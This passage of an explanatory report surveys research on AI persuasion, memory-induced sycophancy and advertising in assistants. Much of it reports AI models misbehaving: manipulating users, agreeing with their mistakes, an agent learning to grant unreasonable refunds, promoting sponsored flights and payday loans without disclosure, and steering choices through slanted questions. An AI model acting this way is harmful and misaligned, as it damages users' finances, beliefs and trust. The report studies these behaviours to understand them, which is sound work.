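A small effect on a few thousand people over a few months doesn't rule out a large effect on a country over decades. In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Cunningham, a former Facebook and Twitter economist, compares the 2020 experiments with the long-term rise in hostility between the parties. Hostility had risen by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, and the experiments changed it by less than 0.03. But Cunningham points out that the experiments reduced people's exposure to political content on Facebook by only about 15%, for about a month and a half. They also didn't change the feeds of participants' friends and families, and took place after Facebook had already reduced partisan content.

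Allowing for all this, Cunningham roughly guesses that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what the experiments measured. An effect of just under 0.03 would then become 0.3 to 0.6, which is between a quarter and a little over half of the rise. Cunningham also says the results are consistent with social media causing the whole rise, but that would require a multiplier of more than 35.

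Feed experiments could be missing the effect that ranking has on the people who write the posts. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently, but they have no reason to when researchers change the feeds of a few thousand volunteers. Milli and colleagues make this point about the 2020 experiments. Stray and colleagues add that less polarised people share less polarising posts, so improving one person's feed should slightly improve their friends' feeds.

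Despite these arguments, Cunningham doubts that social media caused most of the rise in American polarisation. Polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access, and other countries have not seen a similar increase. The short trials neither rule out a large effect nor provide evidence of one.

### Persuasion in conversation

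An assistant can influence people's opinions by suggesting text as they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some received suggestions from a language model set up to favour one side. The suggestions influenced both what these people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. The experiment covered only one topic, and it took place in one sitting, so we don't know whether the new opinions lasted.

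Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested open argument on a much larger scale in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of 19 language models. The researchers had instructed the models to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

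People who talked to GPT-4.5, one of the strongest models of early 2025, moved 10.5 points further towards its position than people who had no such conversation. A 200-word message by the same model moved people 6.9 points. So about two thirds of the effect came from reading a good argument, and the rest from being able to discuss it.

The most successful strategy was to give people facts and evidence, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) distinguish rational persuasion, which relies on open reasons and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. They acknowledge that the boundary is unclear, because a speaker can mislead by choosing which facts to mention. A ten-point shift in an opinion survey could result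 from either persuasion or manipulation.

One method Hackenburg and colleagues used resembles the way companies train assistants on user ratings. They trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the persuasive effect of two open models from 7.3 points to about 9.6. A company with a financial reason to change people's beliefs could therefore use fairly ordinary techniques to select persuasive replies.

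Jones and Bergen also suggest that AI persuasion might have little overall effect, because chatbots arguing for opposite sides could cancel each other out. That's plausible in an election where both parties use chatbots, but less so for a single assistant that leans the same way in millions of conversations.

### How long the changes last

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained, so a ten-point shift would have shrunk to about four points. This is a substantial result for nine minutes of conversation, although, unlike regular users of an assistant, the participants hadn't talked to the chatbot again during that month.

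Some changes last longer. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which conversations tailored to each person's views reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted two months. According to Jones and Bergen, the researchers partly credit the models' knowledge of obscure versions of these theories and of the arguments against them. A specific reason to doubt a theory may still convince someone weeks later, whereas a general impression from a debate is easier to forget.

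The test most relevant to a biased assistant is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment in which an AI system covertly argued for one side on universal basic income, a regular government payment to every citizen. The researchers asked participants about basic income each week and used a more detailed scale at the end. The effect was small, even though the experiment lasted far longer than a single debate.

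Attention probably explains the contrast with the nine-minute conversations. In a debate, the model can spend the whole conversation on its case, and the researchers ask for the person's opinion immediately afterwards. An assistant that persuades covertly has to fit its case around whatever the person came for, and it can't argue openly without becoming less covert. Political views are also hard to shift because people hear about politics from many other sources. An assistant might have more influence over something its user has never thought about, such as which brand of dishwasher is reliable, so the result is only partly reassuring for advertising.

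### What knowing the person adds

Long-term memory would make an assistant much more persuasive if arguments worked far better when tailored to the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in several ways. They gave models the person's initial rating and their explanation of it, and they also trained models on data that included nine further details, such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, an increase of about 5%. No version added more than one point. Other changes made a bigger difference:

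| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of its 200-word message | 3.6 |
| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of one from August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Sending the reply predicted to persuade most (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to give facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

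Each row comes from a separate comparison, so the gains can't be added together. But they suggest that a chatbot can be very persuasive without knowing anything about its user. A company worried about undue influence should probably look first at how it trains its models.

Other studies have found larger benefits from personalisation, and *Annie, Are You Okay?* describes the evidence as mixed. In one experiment it cites, messages tailored to a person's profile worked better than generic ones, even when people knew about the tailoring. The benefit may depend on the type of decision. A good argument about immigration can persuade nearly anyone, but an argument for a slim dishwasher works only on someone who has a narrow gap in their kitchen.

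These tests also used little information about people compared with what an assistant could collect. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that most persuasion studies tailor messages to people's opinions or demographic characteristics. Someone's age and party reveal much less about how to persuade them than a year of conversations about their money, their marriage and what they regret buying. Nobody has shown that a model could use such a record to persuade people more effectively, but the 0.43-point result doesn't rule it out.

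A small average gain from tailoring could also hide large effects on a few people. A gain of 0.4 points could mean that everybody moved 0.4 points further, or that 2% of people moved 20 points further and the rest moved no further. The second pattern would resemble the chatbot that learned to exploit only its vulnerable users.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of chatbot memory, but not its effect on persuasion. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships. The chatbot had either no information about them, summaries of their earlier sessions, or a profile based on a survey. Personalisation affected how people sought advice and shared information. But several other changes, including how close people felt to the AI and how useful they found it, came mostly from repeated use, regardless of the version. If this holds over longer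 periods, an assistant could become influential because people consult it every day, even if it remembers little about them.

### What no study has followed for years

No experiment has yet randomly assigned people to different feeds or assistants and followed their beliefs, tastes and habits for years. Experiments have covered beliefs best, but only for months. There is some evidence on habits, such as the drop in Facebook use that continued after the 2018 deactivation experiment ended, and the accounts that people on X kept following.

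The biggest gap in the evidence is about tastes, although much of the theory about preference shifts concerns them. Changes in taste are hard to measure because what people choose depends on what a system offers. Someone who watches more gaming videos this year than last may have come to like games, or the feed may be showing them more gaming videos. To tell which, researchers would have to offer everyone the same choices outside the platform, before an experiment and again long afterwards.

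A trial lasting years would also lose most of its participants. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 16,823 people answered the first survey and 3,739 answered the last, less than six months later. The company would probably replace the model several times during the trial, so the trial would measure the combined effect of several assistants. The researchers would also need a comparison group willing to go without an assistant for years.

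## What changes when the system remembers one person for years?

An assistant with long-term memory can adapt to one person even if the company never retrains the model, because the model reads the assistant's notes about that person before each reply. In most experiments so far, adding memories or a user profile has made models agree more with people who are wrong. The increase ranges from almost nothing to about 45 percentage points, depending on the model and on what the memory contains. Memory also lets an assistant keep track of a goal that someone stated months ago, which feeds could rarely do, although the case for this benefit rests mostly on argument so far.

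### Where the comparison with feeds breaks down

A feed infers a person's interests largely from the behaviour of similar users. If people who watch the same knitting videos as you also watch videos about sourdough, it shows you sourdough videos. An assistant can also use what you tell it. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) associates stated preferences with a more conscious and reflective process than preferences inferred from behaviour. Talking to an assistant lowers the risk of a wrong guess, since people can correct it when it misunderstands them. But people also confide things that a feed would have to guess, including the kind of weakness that helped the chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues pick out vulnerable users. If the assistant sells advertising, the risk from what people confide probably outweighs the benefit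 of being able to correct it.

An assistant also has more room to persuade than a feed because it can compose its own replies. If nobody has made a video that would talk a particular person into buying a new car, a feed can't show them one. An assistant can write that argument on the spot and mention the person's long commute and bad back. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes older platforms as mediators between creators and audiences, and conversational systems as active parties that can craft arguments and frame choices. An assistant can also add the case against the car, which a feed can't insert into somebody else's video, so its influence depends a lot on how the company has trained it.

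Assistants are clearly safer than feeds in one respect, because their replies don't come from a crowd of creators competing for attention. Creators on a feed learn which posts rank well, so a small bias towards outrage in the ranking can change what thousands of people choose to make. Some of this problem remains when an assistant searches the web, because sellers have a reason to write pages that it will quote.

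Users can also tell an assistant that they are trying to spend less and don't want to hear about gadgets. On a feed, they can scroll past the gadgets or press "hide", and the system has to infer why. Stated goals lower the risk, provided the assistant remembers and acts on them.

When a feed misjudges somebody, they usually lose a few minutes, but an assistant that can shop or book trips can lose their money. If it orders a dishwasher automatically instead of recommending one, the user doesn't get to judge the choice before paying. Miranda Bogen, who runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, worries about assistants carrying information from one part of a person's life into another. In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, she imagines someone who uses one assistant to interpret blood tests and plan a budget, and later has it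 negotiate with life insurers.

Finally, harm is harder to notice because an assistant's replies are private. Researchers can compare how a platform ranks posts in different people's feeds because many of those posts are public, but an assistant's reply may exist in only one account. Bogen adds that safety tests usually examine a model alone, while the risk here comes from the model combined with what it has stored about someone.

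Data donation avoids part of this problem. Dash and colleagues studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who requested their data under the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, and donated it. A sample of that size can show what an assistant saves, but it would probably miss harm confined to 2% of users, because it would contain only one or two of them.

### How an assistant adapts without retraining

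A model's reply depends on its weights (the parameters fixed in training), the memories that the software supplies and the user's new message:

reply = model(weights, memories, message)

Retraining changes the weights for everybody. Saving a note changes the memories for one person, and the same weights then produce different replies. Here is an invented example, in which the home cook from earlier uses an assistant with memory for half a year:

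| Month | What happens | Note saved |
|---|---|---|
| January | The user wants to learn to cook, burns a risotto and complains of being hopeless at it | Finds cooking stressful |
| February | The assistant suggests a half-prepared meal kit, and the user is relieved | Likes meals with little preparation |
| April | The assistant suggests ready meals, and the user, who hasn't practised since January, accepts | Usually eats ready meals |
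| July | The user asks whether a cooking class is worth $200, and the assistant recommends a meal subscription instead | Prefers convenience to cooking classes |

Each reply makes sense given the notes, and the first three notes are true. But the software saved the complaint and not the goal, so by July the assistant is advising against what the user wanted in January. This happens without anyone changing the model's weights or rating a reply.

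Memory can also store which actions earned good feedback. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave models a record of their earlier actions and the feedback on them. In a 100-round customer-service simulation, the agent's behaviour stayed stable for more than 50 rounds, until it granted one unreasonable refund and got a high rating. It learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and by round 60 its behaviour had suddenly become much worse.

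The researchers also wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of them, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did what had earned good feedback in their stored memories, at the expense of the user or the business. Without the memories, none of the models did this. Telling them to treat memories as reference material reduced the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a later test of 11 models, which also found a large shift and only a limited benefit from warnings in the prompt. The cases in the first study were designed to elicit this behavior, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

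### Is this auto-induced distributional shift?

The cooking example is a case of auto-induced distributional shift, in which a system changes its own future inputs. The assistant's suggestions changed what the user did, which changed the user's later requests and the notes about the user.

The system may well have an incentive to do this, in the sense used by Krueger and colleagues, since someone who is content with ready meals is easier to satisfy. But if the weights are fixed and the memory holds only facts about the user, the system has no process that compares results and keeps whatever scored best. The incentive therefore stays hidden, in their terms, but the user's preferences can still drift. Krueger and colleagues point out that lacking an incentive to change people's preferences doesn't give a system an incentive to preserve them.

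But if the notes record outcomes, such as "was pleased when I suggested ready meals", the model can repeat whatever pleased the user, learning from the notes what it would otherwise learn through training. The notes also stay with one person, which context swapping was meant to prevent. The refund agent learned in this way, but it served many customers and didn't need to change any of them, so it is an example of learning through memory but not of a system that gains by changing the person it serves.

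A company could also reveal the incentive from outside, as with A/B tests of models, by trying several memory designs and keeping the one that brought people back most often.

### Does memory make assistants more sycophantic?

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) provides the most realistic evidence. The researchers had 38 American students use a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks, then condensed each student's chats into a memory profile. They gave five models ten requests for advice, based on Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and counted how often a model failed to suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

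Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 30% of cases without any context, and a memory profile raised its failure rate by about 45 percentage points. The profile raised the rate by 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, with no significant change for GPT 5.1. Giving these models the full conversations instead of the profile changed their failure rates by at most 12 points. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain part of the difference.

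Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more controlled test at Meta, reported in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented users. Each message contained a claim, and they measured how often 14 models agreed with it when they should have corrected or questioned it. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised this rate by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose for every model, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message. The effect shrank to 2.4 points when a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message.

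Memories can do more damage when they contain the user's opinion on the exact question. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated conversations in which a user expressed a plausible mistake. They passed these conversations through three commercial memory systems and then asked a model the underlying question. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer, among questions it had previously answered correctly:

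| What the model received | Moral questions | Science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| The full earlier conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes saved by Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Notes saved by MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes saved by Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

The moral questions had two possible answers and came from stories on which most people agree, so the right answers were clear. Since the full conversation did little harm, the main problem seems to be how the software condenses it. Bensal and colleagues found that the systems tend to keep what the user said and drop the assistant's correction, as in the cooking example, where the software kept the complaint. With Mem0, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or challenged it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% if the user had admitted the mistake.

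This suggests a fairly easy remedy. Sycophancy fell substantially when Bensal and colleagues also saved the assistant's side of the conversation, or stored a summary instead of snippets. Memory can also improve answers. When the user had been right, the notes helped the model correct between 72% and 87% of its wrong answers to moral questions, and roughly 40% of its wrong answers in science and medicine.

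Models also misuse the notes they have, so saving better notes won't fix everything. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven memory systems with two models, and every system made both models less accurate on factual questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 74% to between 56% and 63%. With the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, about 61% of the errors in three of the systems came after the software had found the relevant memory.

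Changed preferences were especially difficult to handle. One system gave Qwen3-8B both the old and new preferences in nearly 99% of cases, but the model used them correctly in only about a quarter of those. A user who gave up meat in May may keep getting steak recipes even though the assistant has both facts.

The most alarming figure comes from *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where the median model of the 18 tested failed on 97.8% of the sycophancy cases. GPT-5.2 did best and still failed on 59%. But the researchers had used a search algorithm to find cases that trigger failures, and they counted a case as failed if any of three replies was bad, so these rates are a poor guide to how often models fail in everyday conversations.

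Their tests of possible remedies are more useful. At the strictest setting, supplying only the memories most similar to the question cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14% but raised failures to use a helpful memory from 20% to 97%, leaving the assistant with practically no memory. Xiang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they told a model to be cautious with memories. The model handled conflicts between memory and evidence better, but its score on useful personalisation fell by 13 to 21 points.

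Some effects would be hard for a user to spot, because a person who sees only their own answer has nothing to compare it with. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that on questions with no single right answer, remembered facts such as the user's age, occupation or disability changed the reasoning of four models, even when the final answers still looked plausible.

These experiments leave little doubt that memory can make a model more sycophantic. It is less clear how often this happens in commercial assistants, which now run on newer models and use memory software that outsiders can't inspect. The differences between models suggest that training can prevent much of the problem. But a model that resists a user's mistake when it sees the full conversation may still adopt it from saved notes. In the experiments by Bensal and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6's sycophancy rate on the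 moral questions rose from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0.

### What memories reveal

The donated ChatGPT histories contained 2,050 saved memories. Dash and colleagues found an explicit request to remember something behind only 4% of them, and ChatGPT had saved the other 96% on its own initiative. (They searched for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some indirect requests.)

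About 52% of the memories contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure over career decisions. A user might mention this fear while asking for help with a CV, without thinking of it as something to save. Around 28% contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% contained data in its specially protected categories, most often about health. OpenAI's stated policy was not to save sensitive information unless the user asked. The percentages are approximate because GPT-4o labelled the memories, and it agreed with human annotators on the personal data only 74% of the time.

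Most of the memories (84%) were based directly on what the person had written. But a model can also infer things that nobody told it. Jain and colleagues asked two models to guess the students' political views from two weeks of chats, many of them about coursework and everyday problems. GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses were reasonably accurate for 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45%. When a model could infer a student's politics, its explanations of policy shifted towards that student's views by 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. This shift did not appear for students whose politics the models couldn't infer.

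An inference about a user is harder to remove than a stored fact. Someone can delete a note saying they are short of money, but the assistant may still infer this from their questions about overdrafts, second-hand prams and the cheapest way to heat one room.

### The cost of leaving

Memory also makes it harder for users to leave an assistant that serves them badly. Bogen argues that because language models are fairly interchangeable, companies have a reason to use personal data to keep customers from switching to a better assistant.

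Suppose memory makes an assistant worth an extra $3 a month to its user, and a new assistant would need six months to learn as much, at a steady rate. A user who switches loses an average of $1.50 a month over those six months, or $9 in total. If the new assistant is worth $1 a month more apart from memory, the user needs nine months to recover that loss. The current provider can therefore let its service get somewhat worse, for example by showing more ads, before switching becomes worthwhile. This weakens the market pressure that might otherwise protect users, and the effect grows as the memory becomes more valuable.

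Feeds are also hard to leave, but much of the difficulty comes from losing the friends and creators people follow there. Feeds also store most of what they learn about a user in a form that only their own software can use. An assistant could be easier to leave in this respect, because its saved notes are ordinary text that a user could copy into a rival's product in a few minutes if the provider made them all available.

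Attachment is harder to move than data, and an exported text file won't comfort someone who loses an assistant they feel strongly about. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, expect personalisation to make an assistant feel irreplaceable, because the assistant recalls a shared past and adapts to one person over time. Few people feel this way about the algorithm behind their feed, but users of companion apps have reported heartbreak when a company changed its chatbot's behaviour and grief when a service closed.

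### Holding people to their own goals

Kirk and colleagues use the term "socioaffective alignment" for making an AI system serve a person's goals while taking into account that the system and the person influence each other. They call the main danger "social reward hacking". A system does this by using social cues, such as flattery or apparent affection, to shape what people want so that it gets longer conversations or better ratings while harming their long-term wellbeing. A system with memory has more information about the person to use in this way.

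But Kirk and colleagues also think that a lasting relationship with an assistant could help people become more like who they want to be. The guest who keeps eating potato chips could ask the host to take the bowl away. A feed offers almost no way to make that kind of request, and an assistant without memory would forget it by the next conversation. An assistant with memory can take instructions from someone who has thought about what they want, and apply them later when that person is acting on impulse.

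In the cooking example, this would have required only a different note in January: "Wants to learn to cook, and asked for encouragement after failures." In April, the assistant could have offered a fifteen-minute recipe before mentioning ready meals, and in July it would probably have recommended the class. Kirk and colleagues suggest that an assistant could even deliberately make help slightly harder to get when the user is trying to build a skill.

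Some indirect evidence suggests that this is technically possible. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 failed to use helpful memories properly in only 2% of cases. In experiments by Bensal and colleagues, accurate notes corrected many wrong answers. Neither result shows that an assistant's reminders change what people do. Kirk and colleagues argue their case but don't test it.

A stored goal can also go out of date. If the user tried cooking, disliked it and sensibly moved on, an assistant that keeps bringing up the January goal is a nuisance. Models are still poor at telling which of two conflicting preferences is current. The assistant could ask, but after six months of its suggestions, the user's answer would partly reflect its influence. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it remains hard to distinguish legitimate changes in preference from undue influence.

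The favourable case also needs a provider willing to lose some business. Suppose an assistant reminds a user who is about to order an expensive gadget that they are saving for a cooking class. The user may be grateful, but a company that earns money from the gadget's ad loses a click.

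## Does advertising money alter what an assistant recommends?

Advertising money changes an assistant's recommendations if the company tells the model to favour its sponsors. In experiments, most models given a mild instruction of this kind recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. OpenAI says ChatGPT doesn't work like this, and what outsiders can observe is consistent with that, but they can't see whether advertising revenue affects how the company trains the model.

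Money could influence a recommendation by three routes:

- Payment in the answer: the company instructs the model to promote sponsors in its replies.
- Ads beside the answer: the model writes its reply without any ads, and a separate system adds a labelled ad.
- Pressure on training: no advertiser influences any particular reply, but the company gradually adjusts the model, or chooses between versions of it, in ways that bring in more revenue.

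Nearly all the experiments test paid influence on the answer itself, but the best-known assistants with ads show them outside the answer. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both show ads below their replies, and that Copilot uses an "ad voice" to explain how each ad relates to the conversation.

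Many people already take shopping advice from chatbots. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) cites a July 2026 survey of 2,338 American adults. Among those who use AI at least occasionally, 57.5% said they had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation, and the same share said they had decided against a purchase because of one. These figures rely on people's recollections, so they don't show how often the chatbot changed the decision.

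### Telling a model to favour sponsors

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested whether sponsorship changes what 23 models recommend. Each model played a flight-booking assistant with standing instructions to prioritise a few sponsoring airlines, though this wasn't strictly required. It could choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The researchers picked the sponsors at random, so a model's bias toward a particular airline couldn't explain the results.

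Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

In another test, the user asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 88% of the time. The researchers detected no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers from any model, but on average, 65% of the replies that brought up a sponsored flight did not disclose the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus, one of the most protective models in the first test, did not disclose it 98% of the time.

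The most serious result concerns payday loans, which are short-term and very expensive. A user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the model had instructions to promote payday lenders when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Nine of the ten models in this test recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus did so at most 1% of the time, so a model can refuse to promote something harmful despite a sponsorship instruction.

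Models also recommended the expensive flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64% of the time) than to disadvantaged customers (49%). This is partly defensible, since an extra $600 matters less to someone with plenty of money. But Wu and colleagues had to put clues about the customer's circumstances into each request, whereas an assistant with long-term memory may already have a record of the user's salary or savings. It could then use what people once told it about their finances to steer them towards more expensive products.

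All of these results come from simulated customers and written instructions, and price was the only important difference between the flights. The models are also about a year old, but nearly all of the newer ones that Jiang and colleagues tested also followed hidden sales goals.

### A short request that removed most of the bias

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated these experiments on twelve models. Ten were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two were older OpenAI models that Wu and colleagues had also tested. The sponsored flight still won about half the time. The researchers then added one short sentence to the user's message, trying four versions:

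| Added to the user's message | Sponsored flight, open-weight models | Sponsored flight, OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

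The last request is at most thirty tokens (words or parts of words) long, and it worked better than changing the company's instructions. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 45% to 26% when those instructions told it to serve only the customer, but to zero when the user asked for the table.

But the paper's title overstates the table's effect, because the request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That instruction worked nearly as well without a table, at least on the open-weight models. The experiment therefore shows that a user can override a sponsor by stating a clear rule for choosing. Stating such a rule is easy for flights that differ mainly in price, but much harder for a dishwasher, where noise, size and reliability all matter and the user may not know how to weigh them. The user must also suspect that something is wrong, and a table can't include a product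 the assistant never retrieved.

The models promoted the payday lenders here too, the two OpenAI models in all 200 trials and the open-weight models in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues argue that better-informed users wouldn't solve this problem, because someone in financial distress is in no position to compare offers. That's plausible, but they tried the table request only on flights, so we don't know whether a similar request would have helped with loans. They also counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan" as a promotion, even if it was a warning. They checked 30 replies by hand and put the overcount below 2%, but a sample that small can't rule out an overcount of nearly 10%.

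The flight percentages are also approximate. Maier and colleagues had three language models grade the same replies from the open-weight models, and the share graded as recommending the sponsored flight ranged from 47% to 71%, depending on the grader. The effect of the table request barely differed between graders.

### What happens when real people shop

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments on how people respond to paid promotion within an assistant's answers. In the experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to keep from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five leading models. The software randomly designated a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about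 20% of the time.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
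| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chatbot had little advantage over the search page when it only showed sponsored books first, and the large effect came from what it wrote about them. Labels and a warning reduced that effect by 5.7 points, but the reduction was not statistically significant.

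The models' tactics help explain why the labels had so little effect. The models praised the sponsored books, but they also attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. These last two tactics were the most strongly associated with readers choosing a sponsored book. A label on a sponsored book doesn't show readers that the faint praise for other books is also part of the promotion. The association may not be causal, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation and some readers may have been easier to persuade.

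Describing a book in terms of the reader's own tastes was the only promotional tactic clearly associated with success. In political debates, information about the person made arguments only very slightly more persuasive. Tailoring may therefore matter more for products, even when the model has only one conversation to learn from.

To test whether people who bought what the chatbot promoted were worse off, Salvi and colleagues offered everyone $1 in place of the book they had chosen. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. On this measure, readers valued the promoted books about as much as other readers valued theirs.

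This is less reassuring than it sounds. The software picked the sponsored books at random from titles that already matched the reader's request, so choosing one over another probably made little difference to the reader. A real advertiser may pay for promotion because its product is more expensive or worse. With about 400 people in each group, the experiments could reliably detect only differences of roughly ten points or more. People also chose right after the sales pitch, and the pitch could have raised their opinion of the book as well as led them to pick it.

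When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the $1 again, the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by 1.2 points in the search group. Roughly one in seven of the people who had kept a book after a sales pitch changed their minds. The rest still kept it, which suggests that most of them wanted it. The researchers did not follow up to ask whether people enjoyed reading their books.

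### Do people notice ads inside an answer?

Most people notice the products in a chatbot's answer, but many don't recognise them as advertising. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, had 179 people use a chatbot for about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals and drafting a cover letter. One version had no ads. Another worked relevant products into its replies, using a profile it built from the conversation. A third also added a "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply, which opened an explanation. Each version ran on two models.

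In the groups with ads, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer thought of them as ads. One participant said it felt as if the chatbot "was just giving suggestions". About half of those whose chatbot had the "Sponsored" link didn't notice it. Only a handful clicked on it, while more people asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop showing them.

People rated replies with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than replies with no ads. When they learned about the ads, they called the practice manipulative and intrusive. A company that embedded ads and looked only at user ratings could conclude that people liked the ads. OpenAI's user ratings once favoured flattery in a similar way.

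Each group had only about 30 people, and the chatbot promoted something in every reply where a product was even remotely relevant. Rarer ads might annoy people less and be harder to spot. The study also tested only one label design, a link in the corner. A label beside each product might work better, although most people in the book experiment, which used that placement, still couldn't identify what the chatbot had favoured.

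### Steering by questions

An assistant can also favour a sponsor before it recommends anything, through the questions it asks. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, gives an example with two pairs of headphones that have scores out of ten for three qualities. To make it easier to follow, we can call the first quality sound:

| | Sound | Comfort | Battery life | Price |
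|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 9 | 4 | 6 | 103 |
| Pair B | 4 | 10 | 6 | 114 |

Suppose the maker of pair B is the sponsor, and the assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" A user who cares mainly about comfort will say comfort. So will a user who cares most about sound and then comfort, because the question doesn't mention sound. The assistant recommends pair B to both. In Li's scoring, pair B is worth 0.80 to the user who cares mainly about comfort, and pair A is worth 0.53. For the user who cares most about sound, pair B is worth only 0.52, and pair A is worth 0.76.

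Nobody has lied, and the recommendation follows from the answer. The two conversations are identical, so an auditor who read both couldn't tell which customer got the wrong headphones.

The evidence that an assistant can steer recommendations through the questions it asks is entirely synthetic. In each of Li's 40 invented cases, one model asked a question, a simulated customer answered honestly, and a separate model recommended a product from that exchange without knowing which one was sponsored. A mild instruction telling the first model that the platform would benefit from one product didn't change the recommendations. An explicit instruction to leave out the rival's main strength raised the sponsored product's share of recommendations from 40% to 70%. The customer was worse off in 12 of the 40 cases and better off in none.

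Li doesn't claim that any company does this, and the result for the mild instruction suggests that it won't happen by accident. But memory could make a slanted question more harmful. If the assistant saves "cares most about comfort when buying headphones", what the question left out may affect the next purchase too. A good record of what the user values could also protect them, because an assistant that already had a note about their love of music wouldn't need to ask.

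### What answer independence covers

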